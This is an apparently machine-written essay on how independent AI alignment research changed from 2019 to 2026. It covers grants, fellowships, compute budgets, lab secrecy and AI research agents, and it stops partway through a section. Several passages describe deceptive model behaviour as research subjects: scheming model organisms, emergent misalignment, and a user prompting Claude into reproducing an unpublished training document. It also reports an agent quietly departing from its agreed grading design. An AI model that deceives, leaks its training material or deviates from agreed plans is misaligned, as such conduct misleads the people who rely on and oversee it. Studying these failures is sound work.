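# Independent alignment research from 2019 to 2026: how the path changed as the field became empirical

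## How people worked independently on alignment around 2019

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their designers and users intend. Designers have to express what they want in a form a machine can pursue, such as a score to maximise or examples to copy, and a capable system can satisfy it while defeating their purpose. The field's stock example is a machine told to make paperclips. Its owner would be happy with a few thousand, but the instruction sets no limit. Alignment researchers therefore study how to limit a system's side effects and how to build systems that let people correct them or switch them off, a property called corrigibility.

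Conceptual research addresses such questions mainly through reasoning, mathematics and writing, with few or no experiments on AI models. A conceptual researcher might look for an equation that measures how much a machine has changed its surroundings, then search for cases where the equation gives an absurd answer. Empirical research relies on training, probing or testing AI models. An empirical researcher might repeatedly interrupt a learning program mid-task and measure whether the interruptions distort what it learns. People could do conceptual work alone largely because it needs little equipment.

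Independent alignment researchers work without an employer or university post, usually on a grant or savings, and set their own agenda. Around 2019 this was a recognised way into a very small field. By 2026 most of the field's work was experimental, and newcomers usually entered through a fellowship, a fixed-term programme that selects applicants and gives them a mentor and a stipend. Whether solo work became less viable or only less recommended depends partly on what it required in 2019.

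### From reader to grantee

Newcomers began by reading, much of it on the discussion forum LessWrong and its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum, and learned the mathematics from textbooks. They then wrote public comments, and later posts, hoping an established researcher would notice. With some writing and perhaps a referral, they applied for a grant to cover a few months' living costs. They worked alone, posted their results on the same forums, and applied for another grant when the money ran low.

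People rarely went through these stages in order. Steve Byrnes later recounted that he took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019, while he had a full-time job and children, hoping to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He put together an introductory talk and blogged some original ideas, which turned out to be bad. He then blogged different ones in his free time for about a year before he applied for funding. The fund rejected him and told him exactly what his application lacked, but he found it hard to follow that advice in the time he had. Meanwhile, somebody forwarded the application to others, and a few months later a different funder offered him a grant. He kept his industry job until the new income was secure.

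### The April 2019 grant round

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which turned Byrnes down, was a donor-financed fund that made small grants, many to individuals, from 2017 and announced its closure in August 2026. Its managers published unusually long explanations of their decisions. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) announcement covers $875,150 for 21 grantees. Three organisations received a total of $250,000, and three forecasting projects received $167,000 between them. Five individuals received $130,000 between them, about 15 per cent of the round, to study or research alignment on their own plans.

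Alex Zhu, one of the managers, recommended three grants of $30,000 each for what he called "independent deconfusion research", which means making muddled concepts clear enough to reason with. Nikhil Kunapuli proposed to use theoretical biology and the science of complex systems to study safe exploration (how a learning system can try things out without doing damage) and robustness to distributional shift (whether a system still works when conditions differ from those of its training). His application started from the observation that most mutations kill neither the organism nor its ecosystem, although both are so intricate that one would expect them to be fragile. Anand Srinivasan wanted a framework for proving what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally, based on its architecture and training. For instance, the Go-playing program AlphaGo can represent board patterns and sequences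 of moves, but these aren't expressive enough to represent a plan for a takeover. David Girardo wanted to identify the basic building blocks of hierarchical abstraction, and drew on type theory, category theory, differential geometry and theoretical neuroscience.

Zhu gave almost the same reasons for all three: he found their research directions promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. Girardo also had a recommendation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Zhu disclosed that he and Srinivasan had founded a software company together. He recorded no doubts about any of the three and cited no earlier alignment publications by them. The research involved no experiments that could succeed or fail, so the available test was the judgement of a few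 MIRI researchers, who were to assess its quality afterwards. Zhu did not specify in his write-ups what would have counted as a poor result.

Oliver Habryka, another manager, was far more open about his hesitations. He recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science who wanted relief from his teaching duties. Turner had worked directly on the paperclip problem. His method, Attainable Utility Preservation, penalises an agent for actions that change how well it could pursue other goals, such as grabbing resources or disabling its off switch. As a doctoral student, Turner was independent in his research agenda more than in his employment.

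Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, admired how Turner had approached alignment research. Turner had reviewed a long list of mathematics textbooks on LessWrong and asked readers what to study next. He had started on open problems well before finishing the background reading, written his ideas up clearly and sought criticism early, and he had ended up collaborating with the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Habryka wanted many others to copy this. But he thought that research on measuring impact was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the problems he considered central. He went ahead with the fund's grant because researchers whose judgement he trusted were enthusiastic, and he wrote that without them he would probably have refused or reduced it.

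The fifth grant gave Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study. People later called this an upskilling grant, meaning money to learn and practise for some months with no promise of new findings. Lummis planned to read the standard textbooks on deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), write well-known algorithms from scratch, join a safety reading group in Montreal and then start a doctorate in machine learning. Habryka argued that people on an academic track need time to think about safety before the track draws them into making AI more capable. He felt less sure of this recommendation than of any other he made that round. He did not know Lummis well and had not followed up the good reports he had heard, and he accepted doing less checking partly because the grant was the smallest in the round.

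The managers sometimes relied little on a person's research output when making grants. Tegan McCaslin received $30,000 for work on AI forecasting and strategy. Habryka had looked only briefly at her research, and said his reasons for the grant were that she had proved herself trustworthy in the community and needed time to find the right post. He said he would read her work closely if she applied again in six months to continue independently. Connor Flexman received $20,000 for general research with a collaborator. Habryka disclosed that he shared a house with Flexman and said he had seen no externally verifiable evidence of Flexman's competence.

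The workload helps explain these judgements. A commenter on Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) put the number of applications at almost 100, of which the managers had recommended 23. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that made the final decisions, did not approve two of these, and private donors funded them instead. All five managers were volunteers, and most had full-time jobs elsewhere. Habryka estimated that checking a stranger properly took at least five extra hours, often ten, and that without such checks the average grant would do more harm than good. He turned down some applicants with good plans because he had no quick way to find out whether they could carry them out.

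Commenters disliked this. One wanted a fund where living near a grantmaker, or otherwise knowing one, was not a key part of getting a grant. Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he had written up, and that what counted was a referral from someone he trusted or a public record of good judgement, including forum posts. This addressed the charge of favouring friends, but an able stranger with no referrals or posts was still at a disadvantage. Habryka conceded that the fund ought to invest in better vetting.

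The fund also made no grants under $10,000. Habryka defended this minimum with a rough estimate that each grant cost about $2,000 to administer. A critic replied that a $5,000 grant could easily be worth that overhead, and that the rule tempted people to ask for more than they needed.

Nobody routinely checked on grants after paying them out. Habryka expected to evaluate past grants when their holders reapplied, which he thought most would do. A solo researcher could therefore spend several months on an unproductive direction before anyone was in a position to notice.

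The next round was less than half the size, at $415,697 according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) announcement. It prompted a discussion about who was getting funded, which began with the question *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*. One commenter observed that most of the independent safety researchers in both rounds had little or no online presence, with Turner one of two exceptions. The commenter would have funded people who wrote interesting things about alignment on LessWrong, and named several, including Byrnes and John Wentworth. A fund manager replied that he too was most excited by active online contributors, but that few of them had applied. Some grantees had come through Zhu's networking among people interested in alignment.

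One of the people on the commenter's list then explained that he had applied half-heartedly the round before and failed. He planned to apply seriously next time, but he still had no references because he knew hardly anyone in the research community. He wrote online because he had no colleagues to give him feedback, and he suspected the same was true of others. If he was right, the people who most needed public writing as a way into the field were also the least likely to have referrals to go with it, though he thought the effect was small.

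### Wentworth's case for working alone

Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things and received his first LTFF grant in late 2019. In 2021 he wrote a guide to the path on LessWrong, which is still the clearest account of its attractions. He was then 29, expected to earn about $90,000 that year and chose his own problems. Applying for a grant took him about a day, and he usually got a decision in about a month. He published most of his work on the forums, without dealing with journals.

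He used "independent" in two senses. The narrow sense meant being self-employed, which a person with a mentor could be. The guide was for people who were independent in a broader sense, meaning they had no template to follow and had to decide on their own what was worth doing.

Wentworth argued for working independently because he saw alignment as preparadigmatic, meaning that it lacked the shared questions, methods and standards that tell researchers in a mature science what a good result looks like. He thought this was because the problem had mostly not happened yet and involved technology that nobody had invented. Researchers lacked a good way of framing the questions, as well as answers to them. An organisation hires people to pursue the framing it already has, but somebody with no commitment to a senior researcher's strategy could look for another one, which Wentworth thought the field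 needed. He advised newcomers to bring in knowledge that others in the field lacked. His own ideas about agents had come from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

Without common assumptions, researchers had to justify their choice of problem and tools from the ground up to readers who started from different ones. Wentworth treated this writing as a central part of the job, and researchers also needed it to get funding. He told applicants to begin with questions he named after the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? He guessed that a large majority of those who could answer clearly would get funding. He also told applicants to describe the reasoning and intuitions behind their plans, with plenty of examples. His advice was for people with roughly graduate-level technical knowledge,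 though not necessarily a doctorate, and he expected even someone with his own background to need a few months of preparation before a first grant.

Much of Wentworth's optimism depended on money. Replying to a reader, he described a conversation with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluated grant applications. The two expected to rank applications very differently but to agree on which ones deserved funding. He explained that there was enough money to fund a project even if the evaluator thought its underlying view was probably wrong, as long as the view was plausible. Habryka had treated Turner's research in much the same way two years earlier. This approach suits a field where researchers do not know which ideas are right, but it lasts only as long as funders can afford to back views they doubt.

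One reader objected that working alone is slow, because research intuitions take time to develop and supervision makes everything easier. Few supervisors worked on safety, so the reader suggested that a newcomer might do better with a good supervisor in a related field who would let them pursue safety questions. Wentworth's main premise was that the field lacked a paradigm. The reader replied that, if so, its members should build one by working on concrete technical problems where outsiders could measure the quality of the work. The reader knew of well-known scientists in another field who avoided alignment because they found progress in it so hard to measure. The reader also feared that people would spend too long drafting research agendas and get little done.

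Wentworth already accepted part of this objection in his guide, where he wrote that explaining frames and strategies was a necessary step towards an eventual paradigm. He and the objector both wanted a paradigm, but they disagreed about whether the concepts had to come before the measurable work. He said less about slowness, beyond advising readers to ask experienced researchers directly for comments, since many of them ignored posts that did not look promising.

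Another reader, who had just given notice at work and had about three years of savings, asked how to find out quickly whether he was suited to this work. Wentworth found the question hard because experts disagreed about which research was good. He said an eight-week trial was a little short and 12 to 16 weeks would be more sensible. A second reply suggested skimming a range of research agendas to see whether some looked better than others, since an independent researcher has to judge every day what is valuable. If they all looked the same, independent research was probably the wrong choice. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and when to stop. Beginners with a supervisor can rely on the supervisor's taste for a few years, but those working alone need some of their own from the start.

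Other comments were about the practical difficulties of working independently. One reader worried that people attracted to the image of the independent researcher would quit their jobs without enough savings to fall back on if they failed. Byrnes replied that he had taken a low-risk route, tinkering in the evenings until somebody offered to pay him, but acknowledged that some jobs leave no energy for this. A researcher in France said that self-employment there made it hard to rent a flat or get a loan, and that he ran his grant through a nonprofit that gave him a proper contract.

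### Four years in Kagoshima

Unlike Wentworth and Byrnes, who told their stories after the path had worked for them, a researcher who writes as rmoehn described an unsuccessful attempt in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, where he stayed for family reasons. He began in April 2016 as a research student at the local university, running experiments on interrupting reinforcement learners, and spent much of that year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation. He then supported himself with part-time work. He started to program a planning algorithm, hoping that one organisation would hire him, and improved another's software after it had turned him down.

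In the winter of 2018–19, rmoehn left his part-time job. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, paid for nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020 at $5,000 a month, a rate rmoehn had settled on. He had to cover his own social insurance and save for gaps between grants out of this money. When it ended, he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and one other fund. Both rejected him, and he gave up in March 2020.

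In a separate *Job description* for himself, rmoehn listed the duties of an independent researcher, from finding questions and publishing answers to "Make sure that the money doesn't run out." His farewell post explains why that last duty was so hard. Funding gives a researcher time to study, study builds the knowledge that produces results, and good results, together with relationships in the field, persuade somebody to provide more funding. Relationships also help with results, and they form most easily near the research hubs, a long way from Kagoshima. A weakness at any point weakened the rest. By his own account, his results were not obviously good enough for Christiano to continue, and he knew nobody well enough to vouch for him to the fund managers. He gained a place at a research camp in Toronto but could not find the money to support himself while it ran.

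He blamed his own choices and said that everyone had treated him well. He thought his biggest strategic mistake was chasing results and jobs from the beginning, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning. He had also jumped between areas, starting from scratch each time. One case cannot show how often the path failed, and he had particular handicaps: his location, his modest formal training, and a mind he said was probably better suited to building software than to reading research articles. Still, what he said he lacked closely matches what Habryka had said he looked for: evidence of ability and a trusted person to confirm it.

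In the comments on *I'm leaving AI alignment*, someone who was interviewing struggling newcomers asked the departing researcher what could have made the difference. He thought more funding would have kept him going, but his first answer was a mentor at the start of 2016 who had patience, time for a weekly video call and a clear idea of how the mentorship should work. He later added that the mentor should have noticed the gap in his machine learning knowledge and sent him to study for a year or two. He still did not know how to find such a mentor.

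Another commenter thought rmoehn had looked for work too narrowly. The commenter suspected that, for most people, working as a machine learning engineer elsewhere for a year or two and then joining a safety team would do about as much good as joining one straight from university. rmoehn agreed and could not remember why he had dismissed the idea. His last project had required machine learning engineering skills. He had adapted existing code to test what happens when the overseer of a learning system makes mistakes, and had studied the basics of machine learning for the third time to run the experiments.

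## What experiments require that theory did not

rmoehn's last project had sent him back to the basics of machine learning. The theorists whom the LTFF paid in April 2019 had no such trouble. By 2026 a newcomer to alignment research was far more likely to be in rmoehn's position than in theirs.

### How far the field moved

The change is easiest to follow in MATS, a large fellowship programme that pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors. It started in 2021 as a trial at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), and its initials stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". In SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, the organisers said their goal was to increase the number of people working on alignment theory. Hubinger was the only mentor. In the final phase, each participant wrote an explanation and extension of an existing piece of research, usually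 an Alignment Forum post. When SERI recruited for the second round in 2022, it named six mentors, including Wentworth and Stuart Armstrong, both known for conceptual work.

Experiments took over within about two years. In the summer of 2023, MATS found that a third of its fellows' final projects involved evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do) or demonstrations (staged displays of worrying behaviour). A fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a model performs internally. In the following winter's cohort, MATS counted interpretability in 52 per cent of presentations. An organiser who sorted the same cohort by research agenda put 8 per cent of fellows in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents that MIRI had worked on, and 3 per cent in formal verification. No earlier cohort had focused so heavily on experiments, so these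 figures may overstate the average share of experimental work.

Theory was one of seven tracks in MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme. MATS told applicants that the track's methods were "largely paper, pen, and proof", but some of its mentors wanted people who could run experiments. One group, which applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks, asked for candidates willing to do hands-on machine learning. Another mentor's projects consisted of reverse-engineering trained networks. The programme had grown a good deal, to 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its *Summer 2026* round, so a small share of theorists could still be a fair number of people.

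MATS is one fellowship and therefore weak evidence about a whole field. In discussion of its winter 2023–24 figures, an AI policy researcher objected that fellows' interests depended on whom the programme selected and which mentors it recruited. Another commenter added that funders had been favouring the kind of research large AI companies do. If they were right, MATS would have filled up with experimenters even if theory had remained just as worthwhile.

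Published work leans the same way, though. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) catalogues the year's papers and posts by research agenda. The reviewers went through the year's alignment preprints and every Alignment Forum post, and spent about two hours on each agenda. Their counts for each agenda add up to 826 entries, with some works entered twice. The theory agendas have 65 entries (about 8 per cent), interpretability has 202 and evaluations have 183. These totals are rough. One company listed in the catalogue complained that the links to its work were right but the three titles were made up, apparently by a language model. The reviewers also admitted that they mostly caught work on problems "you can write a paper on already", which would exclude a good part of what Wentworth meant by preparadigmatic research.

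Staff numbers lean even further towards empirical work. A public tally of safety organisations from September 2025 put about 620 full-time-equivalent staff in technical work, roughly 12 of them at groups that the compiler classed as agent foundations or theoretical research. MIRI had been the largest such group, with ten people, until it left the list in 2024. The tally has obvious faults. The compiler entered one organisation twice, and an employee of another thought the headcount listed for it was far too low. The tally also covers only organisations, so it misses most people who work alone. Byrnes appears only because the compiler treated him as a one-person organisation.

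### What made experiments possible

In 2019, alignment researchers who wanted to run experiments usually had to use a small reinforcement learning agent in a toy world, such as a grid. They could interrupt the agent or give it a badly chosen reward, but it had no plans to conceal and could not explain itself. Large language models are closer to the systems researchers worried about. These models follow instructions in ordinary language, write out reasoning, use software and can mislead the person they are talking to. Researchers can therefore test questions about deception and count the results.

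Interpretability researchers developed tools for looking inside the models. A language model represents a piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated things. Sparse coding breaks these lists into a larger set of features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept. In activation steering, researchers add a chosen pattern to the activations while the model is running and observe how its behaviour changes. Several of these tools are free. Arb Research's list of Anthropic's 2025 output includes the release of software for tracing circuits (chains of features that produce an answer) and of Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models.

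Researchers also began deliberately training models to misbehave in known ways, so that others could test whether their methods detect or fix the fault. These models are called "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, where it means a species such as the fruit fly that scientists breed for experiments. One MATS group in autumn 2026 planned to build such models to study scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to comply.

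Alex Turner's career follows the same course. In 2019 the LTFF paid him to work on a mathematical penalty for side effects. By 2025 Arb Research listed him among the safety researchers at Google DeepMind, with a paper on steering the company's Gemini models. It also listed him under inoculation prompting, in which trainers explicitly ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it does not learn to misbehave in general.

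### What one person can get

An experiment needs a suitable model. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are best for solo researchers, who can examine all of their internals. Many of the strongest have come from Chinese companies. At the end of 2025, Arb Research judged that Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's latest model were nominally at about the level of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, though it had informal reasons to doubt they were even that good. Outsiders could therefore study a good model in full detail, but it was weaker than the best models companies were selling.

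Companies let outsiders use their best models through a paid interface that takes and returns text. That is enough to measure how often a model lies or refuses, and some companies also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's examples. But interpretability research requires access to a model's activations, which the customer never sees. In 2024 a Google DeepMind researcher, who admitted to an obvious bias, argued that certain alignment questions can't be studied without working directly on the most advanced systems. The argument is strongest for behaviour that appears only in very capable systems, since finding no scheming in a small model, for example, is little evidence about a large one.

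Compute, the processing time on specialised chips needed to run or train a model, is the easiest input to buy, since anyone with a payment card can rent a chip by the hour. The limit for a person working alone is the cost, which depends heavily on the size of the model.

Engineering skill takes longer to acquire. For its empirical projects, the singular learning theory group at MATS required prior research experience and engineering ability at least at the level of ARENA, a training course for alignment research engineers. ARENA publishes its exercises, so people can do them at home. A solo researcher has more trouble getting someone to check the code. A flawed experiment can still produce a clean and plausible graph, so a careful reader may find its mistakes harder to notice than those in a proof. The same group expected its fellows to arrange calls with teammates to program and debug together,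 and MATS described the Anthropic mentors as sharing infrastructure across their projects, so each fellow does not have to build it. AI agents that write and run experiments now provide some of this help.

Data is easy to get for some questions and hard or impossible to get for others. A researcher who wants to teach a model a bad habit can write a few hundred examples and ask another model to produce thousands more. Finding out where an existing habit came from takes the original training data, and Arb Research noted that the Chinese models mostly come with open weights but closed data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the Allen Institute for AI have released models together with their training data, but these are smaller or weaker than the leading open-weight models. Only the company that runs a system has records of how millions of people use it.

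Unpublished methods are a different kind of obstacle from the cost of chips, because a researcher may not know that they exist. Someone who cannot afford a cluster can at least work out its price, but nobody outside a lab can tell whether its staff tried the same idea last year and dropped it.

### Three budgets

The rough estimates below show where cost starts to rule out solo work. They cover six months, or 26 weeks, of one person's time. Living costs are based on the $6,400 monthly stipend that MATS set for its winter 2027 fellows. That is more than the $5,000 a month Christiano paid rmoehn in 2019, but MATS also provides housing, meals and travel, which an independent researcher would have to cover. Compute costs are based on a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory at an assumed price of $3 an hour, and they rise or fall in proportion to that price.

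A theory project needs no rented chips, so six months cost $38,400.

For the second project, suppose the researcher fine-tunes an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and examines what changed inside it. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on one chip. Training can use adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that the researcher adjusts while the original ones stay fixed. If training takes two chips for three hours and testing takes one chip for two hours, each run uses eight chip-hours. Ten versions of the experiment, each repeated five times to rule out luck, need 50 runs and 400 chip-hours. Researchers do most of their runs to find out what works before the ones they report, so the estimate is five times that, or 2,000 chip-hours and $6,000. Keeping one more chip running for eight hours each working day, to examine the model's activations,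 adds 1,040 chip-hours and $3,120.

The third project repeats the second on an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 16 chips to run with some memory to spare. Training at two bytes per parameter needs about 32. If each training run takes six hours because the model is larger, a run and its test use 224 chip-hours. The same 50 runs multiplied by five then come to 56,000 chip-hours. Sixteen chips running through every working day add 16,640.

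| | Theory project | 32-billion-parameter model | Trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living costs | $38,400 | $38,400 | $38,400 |
| Fine-tuning and tests | none | $6,000 | $168,000 |
| Daily work on the model's activations | none | $3,120 | $49,920 |
| Total | $38,400 | $47,520 | $256,320 |

These sums leave out storage, taxes, insurance and the fees for grading answers with a commercial model, a common way to score thousands of them. The number of runs is the weakest assumption, because a careful researcher might need half as many and one who keeps changing the question might need several times more.

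Even so, the first two projects are close in cost. If chip prices doubled, the study of the smaller model would still cost less than one and a half times as much as the theory project. A funder who could pay for Wentworth could have paid for that study as well. The trillion-parameter study, by contrast, would have used more than half of the LTFF's August 2019 round, and one person would struggle to keep that many chips busy and working correctly.

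Two outside figures suggest that these estimates are about the right size. In 2024, someone discussing new safety organisations guessed that $300,000 would cover about nine months of salaries and compute for a team of three, or roughly $11,000 per person per month. A MATS organiser thought this reasonable but on the low side. The smaller study above comes to about $7,900 a month. The second figure is MATS's compute budget for technical fellows in winter 2027, which is up to $16,000 a month, or two and a half times the stipend. In summer 2026, MATS had offered $12,000 for all 12 weeks. Six months at the new ceiling would cover ten times the smaller study's compute, but less than half of the larger one's.

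Compute alone does not explain why experimental work moved into programmes and organisations, but it determines which experiments a person can do alone. It also makes mistakes more expensive than in theoretical work. A theorist who spends a month on a bad idea loses only time, but an experimenter may also lose the compute budget, with nobody due to review the grant until it ends.

### Had private research made outsiders ineffective?

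Funding does not give independent researchers access to knowledge that the labs keep private. In January 2023 Roman Leventov, who wrote about alignment on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether independent safety research was becoming ineffective for this reason. By then MIRI had kept its research private by default for more than four years. OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its work, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had talked about doing the same.

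Leventov thought that interesting and promising alignment research was often inseparable from research on making AI more capable. The labs did their capabilities research in private, and outsiders could not safely do it in public because publishing it would help everyone build more powerful systems. He concluded that the work safety researchers could safely do without private knowledge was "mostly ineffective". He made a partial exception for interpretability, though he saw it as an aid to alignment rather than a way of achieving it.

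He proposed a private research space in which one safety lab, or preferably a consortium of several, would share its internal knowledge with outsiders who signed agreements on secrecy, competition and publishing. The outsiders would get no salary and report to nobody, so the lab would gain researchers for little more than the legal and computing costs. He saw two weaknesses. The first was that academics have to publish, so the scheme would mainly attract independent researchers, and he suspected that some of them had chosen independence because they were less involved or less able. The second was that each additional member would increase the risk of a leak. He thought that a consortium would ease the first problem and make the second a weaker objection.

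Leventov had adapted the idea from a forum writer, porby, who had admitted that his version did not solve a problem any particular researcher had reported to him. Leventov replied that the problem belonged to the field as a whole, so asking individuals about their needs would not reveal it. porby found the new version more practical than his own but was more hopeful than Leventov about open work. He saw plenty of easy discoveries left in toy models, which are networks small enough to study exhaustively. Researchers could use them to study how a network trades off the number of things it represents against interference between them, and porby expected at least some lessons to carry over to larger models.

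The next three years went better for outsiders than Leventov had feared. In February 2025 researchers led by Truthful AI, a small nonprofit, reported that they had fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers had trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, and had also seen a weaker form of the effect in open-weight models. This effect, emergent misalignment, quickly became a research agenda of its own, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has 17 entries for it. OpenAI's researchers then used their privileged access to trace the effect to features inside a model.

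Labs' secrets also proved less secure than they had seemed. Late in 2025 Richard Weiss, who did not work for Anthropic, prompted its model Claude Opus 4.5 until it reproduced much of a long unpublished document that Anthropic had used in training to shape the model's character. An Anthropic employee confirmed that the text was based on a real document. Arb Research listed the discovery among Anthropic's outputs for the year. Weiss needed patience and ordinary paid access, but the method works only for secrets that a model has memorised.

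The labs also published more than Leventov's argument allowed for. Arb Research listed 21 safety outputs from Anthropic in 2025, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. One of the Google DeepMind outputs reported that sparse coding had done poorly on practical tasks and that the team was giving it lower priority. Sparse coding was the largest interpretability agenda in the catalogue, with 44 entries, and outsiders learned this result without paying for the experiments. But they depend on the labs' willingness to share such findings. If the team had dropped the method without announcing it, people elsewhere could have spent another year on it.

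Leventov's conclusion was too sweeping, since outsiders made at least one discovery that a leading lab then thought worth pursuing. But this doesn't settle whether the outsiders' work was effective, because a list of public papers cannot show how many of them repeated something a lab already knew.

His argument is stronger in areas where most of the people work at the labs. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly on the labs' own teams, worked on training models on feedback about their answers. A person working alone has little chance of adding to that work and can't know what the teams have tried. The estimate for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, was 10 to 50 staff. Filip Sondej and a few co-authors produced three of the 18 entries on unlearning.

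Outsiders to the labs include organisations as well as individuals. Truthful AI, for example, has staff, collaborators and a reputation. Few of the experimental entries have a single author. One that does is Ephraiem Sarabamoun's study of debates between several language models as a way to check an AI's answers, and he used models he could run locally. So the 2025 record is much stronger evidence that small independent groups are effective than that individuals are.

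By 2026, fellowships provided part of what Leventov wanted from his private space. In a MATS stream with Anthropic mentors, fellows choose from projects that the company's researchers pitch, and usually become first or joint first author of a paper. The lab gets extra help, and the fellows learn which questions its staff consider open. But the program selects its fellows and they publish their results, while Leventov had imagined people who kept their own agendas.

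### Ways round the limits

People without a fellowship or employer have several other ways to get models and compute. The simplest is to design the study around a small open-weight model. After emergent misalignment was discovered, other researchers reproduced it in models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. Small models suit questions about how a behaviour arises, but they are a poor way to find out whether the latest commercial system behaves the same way.

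Credit schemes reduce the cost of using commercial models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 of credit, and Anthropic has given free credits to outside researchers working on safety. A thousand dollars pays for many prompts and responses but not for much fine-tuning of a large model. The credits buy the same access any paying customer has, so they don't help researchers who need to see a model's activations.

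Shared clusters come closer to filling that gap. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has run a cluster that safety researchers can apply to use for free. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US government-funded project at Northeastern University, hosts large open-weight models and runs interpretability experiments that researchers submit over the internet, so they don't have to rent 16 chips to look inside one model. In the budget above, a service like this could remove much of the $49,920 for daily work on the trillion-parameter model, but not the larger sum for fine-tuning.

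Most of these schemes require an application, so, as in 2019, someone with no publications or referee has to persuade a stranger that the project is worth the compute. The sums are smaller than a year's living costs, so a refusal does less damage, and a pilot study on a small model gives the applicant something to show. A newcomer in 2019 who wanted to work on the theory of agents had no equally cheap way to produce evidence.

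The obstacles to studying the strongest models are mostly the labs' own rules. Many safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, but OpenAI has shown users only a summary of that reasoning since it released its first reasoning model in 2024. OpenAI's own researchers have studied the full text. Outsiders who want to do the same have to use open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which show all of their reasoning.

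Company rules also forbid many of the requests a safety test would involve, and a lab can suspend an account for making them. In March 2024 a large group of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test their systems in good faith. Since then, labs have started releasing some of their most capable systems to selected organisations first, and adding filters that block requests on subjects such as hacking. Independent researchers can still study the filtered version, but to study the model without its filters they usually need to work with an organisation the lab has approved.

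## What AI research agents change for a person working alone

A researcher who settles for a small open-weight model still has to write the code, run it and find out why it failed. This used to take years of practice or an experienced colleague. When the alignment researcher Ethan Perez listed what makes a strong collaborator, he gave 70 per cent of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly (Hughes and Perez, *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*). AI research agents now provide much of that speed.

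A research agent is a language model that can operate a computer. A person gives it a question and usually some existing code. The agent reads the files, writes programs, starts training runs, looks at the output and tries again, sometimes for days, and then writes a report for the person to check.

### What a solo researcher can hand over

One LessWrong writer described having an idea for an experiment on language models and leaving most of the rest to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code reduced the idea to a test of two factors in four combinations, wrote the protocol and the code, generated the inputs and sent 400 requests to the models. It then started eight more agent sessions to grade the answers, and drafted the analysis. The work took about a day, including two hours of the writer's own time.

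The writer spent those two hours choosing the models, settling how to grade the answers and catching mistakes. Claude once wrote a different kind of grading program from the one in the agreed design. Only one of the eight grading sessions flagged a fault in the data that affected 68 per cent of the runs. Someone who trusted the other seven could have published a result based mostly on bad data.

A person working alone can now hand the literature search, the code, the debugging, the repeated runs and the first draft to AI agents. The person still has to choose a question, decide which measurement would answer it, check that the experiment measured what it was meant to, and judge when to give up on an idea.

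Agents help with concentration as well as skill. Another researcher set Claude to improve results on a sparse-coding benchmark, working in a loop from one text file of instructions. Between rounds he edited the file's list of ideas to try. He had always found it hard to concentrate when he had to start a run and come back an hour later, but the agent carried on with the next step. He also thought it tried ideas from fields he did not know well.

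The machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos used to explore a new idea by building something rough himself or asking a student to run a quick test (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2026). He now gets a first answer from Claude Code and a few days of computing time. This is a large gain for somebody without students, but it also removes a task that a newcomer might once have done for Papailiopoulos.

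### Problems that come with a score

Agents have done best where a computer can score the result. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test of nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

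In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The problems were ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A separate model then checked the code for rule-breaking, such as training on the test questions. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, using small models with at most about seven billion parameters.

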